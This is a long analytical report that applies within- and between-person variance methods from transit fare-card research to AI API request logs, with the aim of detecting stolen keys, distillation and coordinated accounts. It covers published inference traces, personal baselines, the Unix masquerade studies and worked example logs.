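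The method handles routine well but loses information about exceptions. A trip to hospital at midnight and a trip to the beach at noon both become 0, so the two days look identical. A provider looking for misuse would care most about these exceptions.

In Montréal, Deschaintres and colleagues sorted every card's weeks into types, wrote each card's year as a sequence of 51 types, one per week, and counted a rider as regular if the same types recurred. They then grouped riders with similar sequences. Deschaintres (2018), in *Analyse de la variabilité individuelle d'utilisation du transport en commun*, had earlier tried this approach on about 57,000 annual-pass cards. The most frequent riders were also the most regular, and most of them were commuters. Smaller groups worked a four-day week or used their passes mainly at weekends.

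### Fare types and the variance figure

Transport researchers adopted these measures because variance can only be calculated from numbers, and much of what a tap records isn't numeric. Someone who makes two trips every day has zero variance in daily trips, even if the hours and stops are different each time. Clusters and similarity scores can account for time and place, but their results depend on the researcher's choice of time slots, zones and number of clusters, and the within-person and between-person parts no longer add up to a total.

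The older method of splitting variance still works for trip counts. Deschaintres, Morency and Trépanier (2021), in *Développement d'indicateurs de mesure de la variabilité d'utilisation du transport en commun*, applied it to the monthly number of trips on each of nearly two million Montréal cards in 2016. Within-card changes made up 44.3% of the variation. That is lower than most of the diary figures for daily trips, but monthly totals smooth out daily changes. For example, someone who alternates between days with no trips and days with four makes about 60 trips every month.

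The last column below multiplies the published total variance by the within-card share.

| Fare used all year | Total variance | Within-card share | Within-card variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket books, full fare | 31 | 49.6% | 15 |
| Monthly passes, full fare | 756 | 43.6% | 330 |
| Monthly passes, reduced fare | 600 | 60.5% | 363 |
| Annual passes, full fare | 511 | 36.0% | 184 |
| All cards | 428 | 44.3% | 190 |

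In percentage terms, monthly travel varies more among people who buy books of tickets than among annual-pass holders. But because ticket-book buyers seldom travel, their number of trips varies far less, with a typical deviation of about 4 a month, compared with 14 for pass holders. A rule that flagged every card 20 trips above its own monthly average would mostly flag pass holders, who are the network's best customers.

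Low use can also look like regularity. Deschaintres and colleagues scored each card from 0 to 1 on how widely its taps were spread across metro stations. Full-fare ticket-book users averaged 0.29 and annual-pass holders 0.34, so the ticket-book users appeared more regular. But they had visited only 5.7 stations on average, compared with 13.4 for the pass holders, and the researchers attribute their low score to how little they travelled.

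Whether monthly-pass or annual-pass holders appear more regular depends on the measure. The 51-week study found more regular use among monthly-pass holders, while the 2021 paper found annual-pass holders steadier in both time and place. One possible reason is that someone who commutes for ten months and stays away for two repeats the same types of week nearly all year, but their monthly totals vary widely. Neither result shows that having a pass makes people travel more regularly, since people who already commute every day have the most reason to buy one.

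### When a card is not a person

All these studies measure cards but usually describe the results as the behaviour of people. This is reasonable for the Gatineau data because the cards carry a photograph of the holder, though the database still contains about 2% more cards than users (27,033 cards for 26,481 users). Requiring cards to be active at both the start and end of the period removes most of the replaced cards, but also removes everyone who moved to or left the city in between.

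The link between card and rider is weaker in Montréal. Some cards belong to a named person, but others are anonymous and people can lend them. STM's *OPUS cards and other fare media* includes the rule "One card, one customer", but this forbids sharing only among people who travel at the same time. Cards also expire, according to ARTM, the region's transport authority. Deschaintres and colleagues point out that a rider who renews a card appears in the data as two riders.

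A replaced card can have a large effect on the variance. If a rider makes exactly 40 trips every month and gets a new card at the end of June, the rider's own variance is zero, but each of the two cards has six months with 40 trips and six with none. Each card therefore averages 20 trips a month with a within-card variance of 400, more than twice the average for all Montréal cards. The 2021 analysis included every card with at least one tap, so it would include cards like these. An analyst who sees only the taps cannot tell whether the second card is a replacement or belongs to someone who moved to the city in July.

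Shared cards cause a different error. If a commuter lends a card to a retired parent at weekends, differences between the two people appear as variation within one card, much as they did when the Seattle analysis treated a household as a single unit. Occasional lending will make the card look irregular, but lending it every Saturday may make it look regular, with a weekly pattern that neither person has.

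People who use several cards at once are harder still to recognise. If a rider makes two trips every day but switches between two cards from one day to the next, the rider's daily total stays constant while each card alternates between two trips and none. An analyst can see the constant total only by adding the two cards together, which requires knowing that they belong to the same person. Gatineau's transit authority stores information about users separately from their boardings to protect their privacy, and the researchers received only the anonymous card numbers.

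## How genuine heavy use of AI models differs from commuting

Most published studies of AI traffic come from engineers who want to run servers more efficiently. They study the timing of requests because a hundred requests in one second strain a server more than a hundred spread over an hour. These studies don't split request counts into within-account and between-account parts, but their figures show that usage on a busy account has little in common with a busy commuter's travel.

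### The published traces

Engineers call a log of real requests a trace, and usually remove the text before sharing it. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trace from a regional provider that gave more than 3,000 users access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft collected a trace from two Azure services on 11 November 2023, and its *Add Azure LLM Inference Dataset 2024* describes a later, week-long trace. *ServeGen* covers Alibaba Cloud, and Nixon and colleagues cover the Chutes platform.

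Three studies focus on agents, programs that let a model carry out a task over many steps. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a general-purpose agent platform at the Chinese company Ant Group. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent that Alibaba sells by subscription. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

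| Trace | Period | Size | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BurstGPT* | 213 days | 10.31 million requests | Not reported |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 1 week | Not reported | No user numbers to calculate it from |
| *ServeGen* | 4 months | 3.54 billion requests | One model: 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of requests. Another: 10 of 25,913 sent half |
| Nixon and colleagues | 1 year | 6.12 billion requests, 314,970 users | A small number of users sent very many requests |
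| Zheng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 11.7 million requests, 948,400 sessions | Top 5% of sessions made 56% of requests |
| *SMetric* | 2 hours | Two large clusters | Top 25% of sessions used over 80% of tokens |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 8 months | 357,000 requests, 43 developers | Not reported by user |

Only the Alibaba Cloud figures show how concentrated use is among accounts. The session figures can't show this because a session is one continuing conversation or job, and an account can have many. *ServeGen* describes use of its reasoning model, which had 25,913 clients, as less skewed than use of the others. Even so, that model's ten largest clients averaged about 2,600 times as many requests as the other clients.

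Engineers measure burstiness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. It is 0 for evenly spaced requests, about 1 for requests that arrive independently at random, and higher for bursts. A program that sends 100 requests one second apart, waits an hour and then starts again has a coefficient of about 9.7. But if it runs all week, it sends almost the same number of requests every day, so its within-account variability in daily counts is close to zero. A provider therefore has to measure burstiness and daily variability separately.

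In *BurstGPT*, chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night and at weekends. API traffic, about 95% of the requests, came in bursts with no clear daily or weekly pattern. The researchers suspect automation caused this. On Alibaba Cloud, requests to the largest general-purpose model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday. Requests to a role-playing model, which people mostly reach through chatbots, showed no bursts on the day studied. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic to most models was bursty and that busy periods tended to persist.

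These figures mostly describe all the traffic to a model. *ServeGen* also examined individual clients and traced most of the irregularity to a few of the largest. Over 48 hours, the top clients' burstiness and request lengths stayed fairly stable while their request rates rose and fell. If this is true more generally, daily volume is one of the worst ways to recognise a customer, and the usual length and spacing of its requests would work better. Two days of data on a few large clients aren't enough to show whether the pattern is general.

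### One account and one commuter

A traveller can only be in one place at a time. If the same fare card is used on buses at opposite ends of a city within five minutes, either two people are using it or the log is wrong. This test doesn't work for an AI account, because an account can have thousands of requests in progress at once. In the year-long Chutes trace, about half of the requests from one user to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, too quickly for anyone to have read the answer.

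In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of parallel work among Codex users. In one week of June 2026, about a third of users outside OpenAI had at least two agents running at the same time. Among OpenAI's own employees, 89% did, and nearly 29% ran five or more. The median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, because the hours of agents running at the same time are added together. These totals exclude batch scripts, so they reflect work that people gave to agents interactively.

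Commuting also follows a regular schedule because jobs do, whereas much API use follows projects. Suppose a law firm sends nothing for two months, then 30,000 requests a day for eight days while it sorts documents for a trial, then nothing again. The firm's earlier usage wouldn't help predict those eight days, and a longer history would help only if it included a similar trial. Nixon and colleagues show a milder case, in which a heavy user spent most of a month on a few models but briefly tried many others.

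AI use also grows much faster than travel. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. A personal baseline fixed in November would have flagged most of those people by June. Growth elsewhere is probably slower, because OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and are strongly encouraged to use the models, but a baseline for an AI account still has to change as use grows.

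The largest difference is in scale. Trips take time, which keeps daily counts low. The variances that Pas and Koppelman reported for Reading imply a typical deviation of about two trips a day. Requests to computers have no similar limit. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (2026) gives figures for cloud functions, which are small programs that run when somebody calls them. In one dataset from Huawei, the median user made 4 calls a day, the mean was 1.56 million and the largest user made up to 915 million. Those aren't AI requests, but customers automate both in similar ways. Session costs were also skewed among the 43 developers in *TraceLab*, where the average session would have cost $9.70 at list prices and the median session $0.61.

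### Who is behind an account

Even in the simplest case, where one person uses an account, the account may show only part of that person's AI use. Of the 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both. Someone who switches from one to the other for a week seems to stop work at one provider and start suddenly at the other.

When a team shares one API key, the key's log mixes the habits of several people, as the log of a lent fare card does. Requests may continue into the evening because one colleague starts late, and they may double when somebody joins the team.

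A company may put a model inside its own product, so that its account carries the requests of all the product's customers. *ServeGen* defines a client as either an end user or an application such as a chatbot, without separating the two. In *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's share prospectus, 程 (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of the company's 2025 revenue. Some investors had guessed that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that each serve many programmers. A customer's share of revenue isn't the same as its share of requests, but a provider would be badly wrong to treat such a customer as one very busy person.

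The number of people behind an account also affects how steady its use looks. Suppose a product's account serves 10,000 customers, who each send 10 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If they behave independently, the account averages 100,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of only 2,000, because the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of people. The standard deviation is 200% of the average for one person but 2% for the account. An account with steady use may therefore serve thousands of people whose individual use is erratic, and a sudden jump in its use deserves more attention than the same percentage jump in a personal account. The calculation fails if the customers all react to the same event, because their changes in use don't cancel out.

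A reseller's account can look just like a product company's account, because both pass on other people's requests. Whether the reseller has permission depends on a contract, which request counts don't show. The provider may not even be able to tell which requests belong together. *SMetric* reports that requests arrive without a session number and that proxies may hide where requests came from, so the sessions had to be reconstructed afterwards.

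Finally, a person may own the account but use agents for most of the work. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents were 19.5% of the observed users on a research computing cluster but submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

### Why agents repeat themselves and work at night

An agent sends a task to the model, and the model replies with a request to run a tool, such as one that reads a file. The agent runs the tool and sends back the result, and this loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. In the average session that Zhu and colleagues logged, people started about 9 of these steps and the agent started about 74.

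The requests are repetitive because models don't retain earlier requests. Each request must include the whole session so far, so the fiftieth is mostly a copy of the forty-ninth. *SMetric* reports that in both clusters, over 80% of the input repeated text the cluster had already processed. Some text also repeats across sessions, because everyone who uses the same agent software sends the same opening instructions. These instructions made up 18% to 20% of the repeated text. Two strangers using the same coding tool will therefore send long passages that match word for word, and a provider that looked for identical text would link their accounts.

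Agents can also run while their users are asleep. On Ant Group's platform, automatic triggers started 36% of tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that these tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day, while the tasks people started followed the working day. Many of the automatic tasks recurred, and 88% of the recurring tasks were in groups that typically repeated at least every half hour. An agent that checks a mailbox every five minutes will do so 288 times a day, including on Sundays and public holidays.

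The automatic tasks were generally smaller than those started by people, with 16 requests at the 99th percentile against 39. Sessions in which people started every task accounted for 80% of the requests in the busiest 5% of sessions. Night-time activity and high volume are separate traits here, and both are common among legitimate users. Round-the-clock use therefore becomes a weaker sign of distillation as more customers leave agents running.

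### What moves honest accounts together

Unrelated customers often change their behaviour at the same time because they respond to the same event, such as a model release. In the Chutes trace, early DeepSeek models dominated in spring 2025 and lost ground to newer models over the year. But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers of another service kept using older models after newer versions came out. The paper suggests that a customer who has tested an application on one model has good reason not to switch. After a release, some accounts may therefore switch on the first day, some several months later and some never.

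New products and company decisions have similar effects. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, a period in which OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts. Inside OpenAI, Codex's share of the tokens generated in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. Johnston and colleagues could use staff records to interpret this rise, but someone with only the request log would see many accounts with little in common start the same kind of work in the same few weeks.

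Price changes can move customers between providers. Li, He and colleagues calculated that choosing a provider for each request would have made the model Qwen3-32B 37.8% cheaper to use than through its official service. Routing software can make that choice automatically, so a price cut could bring a provider hundreds of new heavy accounts within an hour.

When a service fails, accounts go quiet together, and when it recovers, their programs resend the failed requests, pushing usage above its normal level. Smaller failures are also frequent enough to matter. In *BurstGPT*, an average of more than 5% of requests to ChatGPT's chat service failed. Deadlines also synchronize usage, but more slowly. Research groups that have never met all run their last experiments in the week before the same conference deadline, and accountants are all busy before taxes are due.

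### Logarithms, ranks and customer types

The sums of squares used for travel diaries are almost useless for raw request counts, because the largest accounts dominate the totals. Suppose an account that normally sends a million requests a day sends 10% more. Its deviation is 100,000, so its squared deviation is 10 billion. If another account jumps from 100 requests to 10,000, its squared deviation is about 98 million, less than 1% of the first, although a hundredfold jump is far more surprising than a 10% rise.

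Logarithms turn ratios into differences. In base 10, a 10% rise adds 0.04 and a hundredfold jump adds 2, whatever the size of the account. When these changes are squared, the jump counts over 2,000 times as much as the rise. Logarithms also make it easier to remove changes that affect all accounts by the same proportion. If a new model leads every customer to send 50% more requests, the raw increase may be 50 for one account and 500,000 for another, but both logarithms rise by 0.18, so subtracting a single day effect removes the increase from both.

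Days without requests are a problem for a logarithmic scale because zero has no logarithm. Analysts often add one to every count first, but then a move from 0 to 9 requests counts as much as one from 999 to 9,999, so small changes in nearly idle accounts look large. Analysts can avoid this by replacing each count with its rank, either among all accounts that day or among the account's own days. However, the busiest account could then send ten times as much and still rank first. Both methods also hide the size of the possible harm. Doubling from 5 requests to 10 looks the same on a logarithmic scale as doubling from 5 million to 10 million, so a provider would still need the raw counts to decide which case to look at first.

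Rescaling doesn't help when an event affects only some customers. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 1,000 requests a day, and 100 of the accounts belong to programmers. A new coding model comes out, and the programmers' requests double. The average over all accounts rises to 1,100. After subtracting this day effect of 100, each programmer's account is still 900 above normal, and because this happens to all 100 on the same day, they look like a coordinated group. None of them stands out when compared only with other programmers.

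The provider therefore needs to sort customers by type before comparing them, for instance into chat users, coding agents, batch jobs and products with their own customers. Customers may not describe themselves accurately, and clustering their traffic requires the same kind of arbitrary choices that affected the smart-card studies. An operator who knows the types can also imitate the one in which odd behaviour is least likely to stand out.

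### What the public traces leave out

Most public traces don't track accounts from one day to the next, so they can't be used to separate within-person from between-person variation. Microsoft's 2024 trace contains only the time of each request and its numbers of input and output tokens, and Microsoft says privacy requirements prevent it from seeing the content of prompts. The public *BurstGPT* files don't identify users either. *ServeGen* used client identities in its analysis but released statistical models of clients instead of their full records. Those models are good for testing servers, but the simulated clients show only the patterns that the designers built into them.

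Two of the traces do follow users. Zhu and colleagues replaced names with stable pseudonyms, so an analyst can follow one developer for months. But their sample is 43 developers logging their own research work, so an analyst can learn little from it about insurers, resellers or thieves. The trace from Nixon and colleagues is the best public data for estimating how much accounts vary, although a customer who changes accounts appears as two users, much like a rider who renews a fare card.

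None of these traces includes labels for which accounts broke the rules. A researcher could use the Chutes data to calculate an intraclass correlation, build personal baselines and list the accounts that departed from them, but couldn't check how many of the listed accounts were abusive or how many abusive accounts the list missed. The baselines might also be inaccurate, because any abuse in the trace is mixed in with ordinary use.

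## Stolen keys: comparing an account with its own past

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took a company's AI API keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks. With it, they supported attacks on other organisations and worked on an online shop for stolen payment-card details. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

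A stolen key still works, so the provider's log records the thief's requests under the owner's account. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one reason keys are worth stealing. But the account also has a history from before the theft. Key theft is the kind of misuse best suited to within-account comparison, because the user changes while the account stays the same.

### The personal baseline

A personal baseline is the level and spread of use expected of an account, judged mainly from its own past. The simplest way to use one is to calculate how far today's use is from the account's mean, in units of the account's own spread:

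z = (x − m) ÷ s

Here x is today's number of requests, m is the account's daily mean and s is its standard deviation.

The small insurer that summarises claims sends about 2,000 requests on a normal weekday. Suppose the standard deviation is 400. If a thief adds 1,500 requests, the total rises to 3,500 and the score is 3.75. If daily counts followed a normal distribution, one account would score above 3 about once in 740 days, but a provider with 100,000 such accounts would see about 135 of these scores every day without any thieves. The real number would be higher, because request counts have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts.

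The same theft would be invisible at the translation company, which sends 60,000 requests a day. If its standard deviation is 5,000, an extra 1,500 requests raise its score by only 0.3. When the insurer sends 9,000 requests on the Monday after a hailstorm, its score is 17.5, nearly five times the score for the theft.

Some thefts are large enough for almost any rule to catch. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, somebody ran up $82,314 in charges on their key in 48 hours, a daily average roughly 6,900 times their usual spending. One of the developers complained that this was not "normal variability". A reader replied that a prototype going live could look the same.

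An idle account has no spread, so s is zero and the score is undefined. If s is tiny, one test request from the owner looks extraordinary. The provider therefore has to set a minimum for s. It also has to check usage more than once a day. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a project that had been idle since November 2025 until someone ran up about $6,000 in some 40 minutes in April 2026. Google's automated systems suspended the project soon after the spike, but by then the charges were on the bill.

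### Accounts with little history

A new account's mean is unreliable because it rests on only a few days. The average of similar accounts is reliable as an average, but this particular customer may be nothing like the others. The usual solution is to combine the two:

expected use = w × the account's own mean + (1 − w) × the group's mean

w = B ÷ (B + W/n)

B is the variance between accounts, W is the variance within an account, and n is the number of days observed. Travel researchers estimate the same two variances from diaries. The formula comes from weighting each mean in inverse proportion to its error variance. As an estimate of the account's true level, the account's own mean has error variance W/n, which shrinks as days accumulate, and the group's mean has error variance B, which does not depend on n.

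| Days observed | w if B = W | w if W is three times B | w if B is nine times W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Suppose similar customers average 1,000 requests a day and a new customer sends 5,000 on its first day. If B = W, the provider should expect 3,000 the next day. If the customer averages 5,000 over nine days, the estimate rises to 4,600. After one day, the weight on the customer's own average equals the intraclass correlation, which was 0.44 for trips in Reading.

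Security researchers use the same formula. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, give a user's own history a weight of n ÷ (n + κ) and the rest to the average for people in the same role. Their κ corresponds to W/B, and they set it to 3 in their experiment, as in the middle column of weights.

The weighted estimate improves the mean, but the provider also needs to know the spread, which is hard to estimate from a few days of data. Even if an account's counts follow a normal distribution, with only five days of history the cut-off has to be about 7 standard deviations instead of 3 to give the same rate of false alarms. The provider could use the group's spread, but in both travel diaries and fare card data, people with similar averages can differ greatly in how much they vary.

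More history doesn't help if the account was opened for misuse. If the operator runs it at full volume from the first day, its usage never departs from its past, and after nine days the formula gives 90% of the weight to a record made up entirely of misuse.

Providers limit what new accounts can do, which partly spares them from having to judge those accounts. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes monthly spending caps that rise automatically as usage and payment history grow. The cap is $250 for a new paying account, $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and at least $20,000 after $1,000 and 30 days. These caps limit the damage from a new account, but they protect an old one much less. A customer who spends $180 a month passes the $1,000 mark in the sixth month and can then have a cap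 more than 100 times their usual monthly bill.

### When honest use changes

A legitimate new project can make an account's past usage a poor guide to its present usage, just as a stolen key can. Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, a guide to a usage alert, lists scheduled batch processing and data analysis as causes of false alarms and suggests exceptions for the times when they are known to run. Ghantasala and colleagues similarly filter out activity that the organisation expects, such as a quarter-end batch job or a planned migration. A company can do this for its own staff, but an AI provider usually doesn't know its customers' plans unless they share them.

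A provider can also slow all sudden growth in usage. Anthropic may refuse some requests when an organisation's usage rises sharply, and it advises customers to increase their traffic gradually. This gives the provider and the key's owner more time to notice a theft, but it also delays legitimate launches.

Baselines must be updated as customers' use grows, so a thief who isn't noticed at first has a good chance of staying unnoticed as the stolen use enters the baseline. Suppose the provider calculates the insurer's baseline from the latest 14 working days, and the thief adds 1,500 requests every day. The score is 3.75 on the first day. On the second day, the baseline includes the first day of theft, which raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and the score drops to 2.5. After seven days of theft it is 0.9. A theft lasting three weeks, like the one Anthropic described, would have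 filled the whole window by the end.

To prevent this, Ghantasala and colleagues leave flagged activity out of the baseline until someone has reviewed it. That works if activity on the first day triggers an alarm, but with a cut-off of 4 instead of 3, the insurer's thief would never have triggered one.

### Task, hours and tools

Volume is only one of an account's usage patterns, and often not the most stable. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes baselines for each person, device or program that also cover new applications, new datasets, activity at hours the user has almost never worked, and the order of events.

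These habits have no mean or standard deviation, so the analyst measures how rare each value is in the account's past. Ghantasala and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each value's frequency, after adding one to every count so that a value never seen before gets a finite score. If the insurer has sent 10,000 requests, 1,500 of them between 10 and 11 a.m. and none between 3 and 4 a.m., a request at 10.30 scores 1.9 and one at 3.30 scores 9.2.

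A small theft from a large account can be detected if the stolen key is used for requests the account rarely makes. The 1,500 extra requests that were too few to notice in the translation company's volume would stand out if they were for software and the company had only ever requested translations. To see this, the provider needs the text, or at least an automatic label for each request. Without either, it may still see a change of model, unusual prompt lengths or a tool the account has never used.

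Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists several alerts of this kind already in use. They cover request volumes that are unusual given a resource's history, changes in the network addresses or software used to access it, and applications that call their tools in unexpected ways. Microsoft warns that valid requests can trigger the alert for changes in access. Another alert, for kinds of sensitive data that a model hasn't previously passed on, is initially off for new resources.

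Adding more comparisons also adds false alarms. If a provider checks ten independent habits and each check wrongly flags 1% of honest days, 9.6% of honest days will trigger at least one flag. Comparisons also help less when an account's normal use is very varied. A product with thousands of customers may send every kind of task at every hour, so little of what a thief did with its key would look unusual.

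### Masquerades on Unix

Researchers were comparing accounts with their own past use to detect use by someone else long before anyone sold access to language models. *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) defines a masquerader as someone who uses another person's computer account. The researchers recorded the names of 15,000 commands run by each of about 70 users of Unix, an operating system that people control largely by typing.

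The researchers chose 50 people at random as account owners and used the other 20 as masqueraders. Each owner's first 5,000 commands served as a clean history. They divided the next 10,000 into 100 blocks of 100 commands and inserted blocks from the masqueraders at random. A masquerade had a 1% chance of starting at each block and an 80% chance of continuing into the next. This produced 40 masquerades, and the people running the detectors didn't know where they were.

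| Method | What it compares with the owner's history | False alarms | Masquerade blocks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the owner, especially ones few people use | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Compression | How well old and new commands compress together | 5.0% | 34.2% |
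| Sequence-match | Runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| IPAM | How well the past predicts the next command | 2.7% | 41.1% |

Schonlau and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 1% for the first four methods, and none achieved it. When they adjusted the cut-offs afterwards, the best methods missed about 70% of masquerade blocks at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 30% at 5%. False alarms often came in long runs, probably because an owner who starts a new kind of work keeps doing it.

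The most successful methods also used information about other people. The uniqueness method, which did best at false alarm rates between 1% and 5%, gives more weight to a new command if few people in the group use it. It worked better with one cut-off for everyone than with a separate one for each owner. The Bayes method pulls each owner's command frequencies towards the average for all users, much as the weighted estimate does for a new account.

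Leaving suspicious activity out of the baseline also had a drawback. The compression method updated an owner's history only with stretches that had raised no alarm, so the history gradually lost the owner's more unusual days. The cut-off fell, and the method began to flag normal variation as an intrusion.

The masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. The researchers considered this a worst case, since a real intruder would probably act more strangely. But the test was easier than detecting a stolen API key in one respect, because each block came entirely from the owner or entirely from the masquerader, while a thief and an owner can use the same key in the same second.

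### Results from 2026

Newer detectors have more data, but still raise many false alarms. Ghantasala and colleagues used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory to test a detector that combines personal baselines with comparisons between peers. The records include attacks staged by a red team, a group that tests an organisation's defences. Only 60 of the 13,102 user-days in the test included such an attack. Their detector scored a randomly chosen attack day higher than a randomly chosen ordinary day 73% of the time, but a detector that used only simple daily counts did so 76% of the time. At about ten alerts a day, their detector found 7 of the 60 attack days, and about 95% of its alerts were false.

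With so few attack days, the gap between 73% and 76% may be due to chance. The researchers also point out that a few malicious logins are hard to detect among a day of the owner's normal activity, and the same would be true of a thief's requests on a busy API key.

Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, had better results at CrowdStrike, a security company whose customers' accounts are targets. Their system calculates how often each user has used a given browser or device. It also uses the reputation of the network address, details of the customer and any open security investigation. They found that unusualness alone didn't separate malicious from harmless use. For instance, a rare company VPN looks anomalous but is usually harmless.

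In a five-month live trial, investigators confirmed abuse in 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13.3%), compared with 71 of 1,925 from the older rules (3.7%). The older system's high and critical alerts had missed 19 of those 23 cases. Still, more than six in seven of the new system's reviewed alerts were false, and the personal baselines account for only part of the improvement. The trial also can't show how many cases both systems missed.

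A false alarm about a stolen key need only be a minor nuisance, because the provider can ask the honest owner whether they recognise the new usage. A wrongful suspension can shut down a customer's product. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the Mexican developer wanted a temporary freeze until somebody had reviewed the spike, along with spending caps for each API. For a jump of that size, a short freeze seems reasonable even if it might interrupt a launch.

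A thief with several keys is much harder to catch this way. Anthropic also describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. If the 1,500 extra requests a day were spread evenly over ten accounts like the insurer's, each would receive 150 and its score would rise by less than 0.4. Even the average of 30 such days would score only about 2 against a long, clean history, which is too low to act on in any one account.

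## A worked API log: what the two-way split misses

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an analysis that splits the variation in an AI provider's request log into within-account and between-account parts. The nearest study, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), modelled the trend within each of 52 people, using 140,000 prompts from their donated chat histories. Over time, more of their personal questions were requests for the model to judge or decide for them. The study measured this change in the kind of request but didn't cover request volumes or misuse.

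Researchers have made similar comparisons with other digital records. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) splits the emotional tone of what people saw on their phones each day into between-person and within-person parts. *Characterizing Individual Communication Patterns* (2009) compares nine measures of people's communication over four semesters. On almost all of the measures, more than 80% of people varied less over time than people differed from one another. Travel diaries look much less stable, but semester-long figures smooth out daily changes, as Montréal's monthly totals did.

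None of this shows how the split would perform on an API log that includes coordinated accounts. The invented logs below test that, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

### Two logs with the same split

Two logs each record four accounts sending requests for four days. In the first, the accounts' daily request counts rise and fall together. In the second, each account has the same four daily counts in a different order.

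| Account | In-step log, days 1 to 4 | Staggered log, days 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 2, 8, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 6, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 2, 8 |
| 4 | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 6, 2, 8, 4 |
| Daily total | 8, 32, 16, 24 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |

Every account in both logs averages 5 requests a day, so the between-account sum of squares is 0. Each account's counts differ from that average by 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. With four accounts in each log, the within-account sum of squares is 80 in both. An analyst with only these two figures couldn't tell the logs apart.

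In any log, the between-account part depends only on each account's average, and the within-account part depends only on how far the account's counts lie from that average. Changing the order of an account's days changes neither. Four days can come in 24 orders, so the four accounts' counts can be arranged in 24⁴, or 331,776, ways, all with the same split of 0 and 80. In some arrangements the accounts move together, in some they take turns, and in most there is no pattern. The two parts therefore can't reveal synchrony, however many days the provider has on record, and neither can the intraclass correlation, which is calculated from them.

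### Adding a day effect

The day effect that travel researchers use for weekdays does take account of which day is which.

In the in-step log, the day averages are 2, 8, 4 and 6. Their squared distances from 5 add up to 20, and multiplying by four accounts gives a day effect of 80. That is all the within-account variation, so the residual is 0. In the staggered log, every day averages 5, so the day effect is 0 and the residual is 80. For four unrelated accounts with this much variation, the day effect would average about 20.

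So the day effect distinguishes the two logs, but the provider can't tell from it why the accounts moved together. Four offices busy on the same weekdays would produce the in-step log, and so would one operator running four accounts. To separate these explanations, the provider needs to know what other accounts did on the same days.

### A term for groups

A fuller model has a place for that comparison:

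use = overall mean + account + day + group-by-day + residual

The account term is an account's lasting difference from the average. The day term is the rise or fall that all accounts share on a given day, and the group-by-day term is the further rise or fall that one group of accounts shares that day. The remainder is specific to one account on one day.

Suppose the provider's log contains all eight accounts, four of them in step and four staggered, and the provider knows which are which.

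| Accounts in the log | Between accounts | Day | Group-by-day | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in step | 0 | 80 | – | 0 | 80 |
| Four staggered | 0 | 0 | – | 80 | 80 |
| All eight | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The daily averages across all eight accounts are 3.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which gives a day effect of 40. The in-step accounts are still 1.5 below the day's average on day 1 and 1.5 above it on day 2, while the staggered accounts differ from it by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Over all four days, the group differences contribute another 40.

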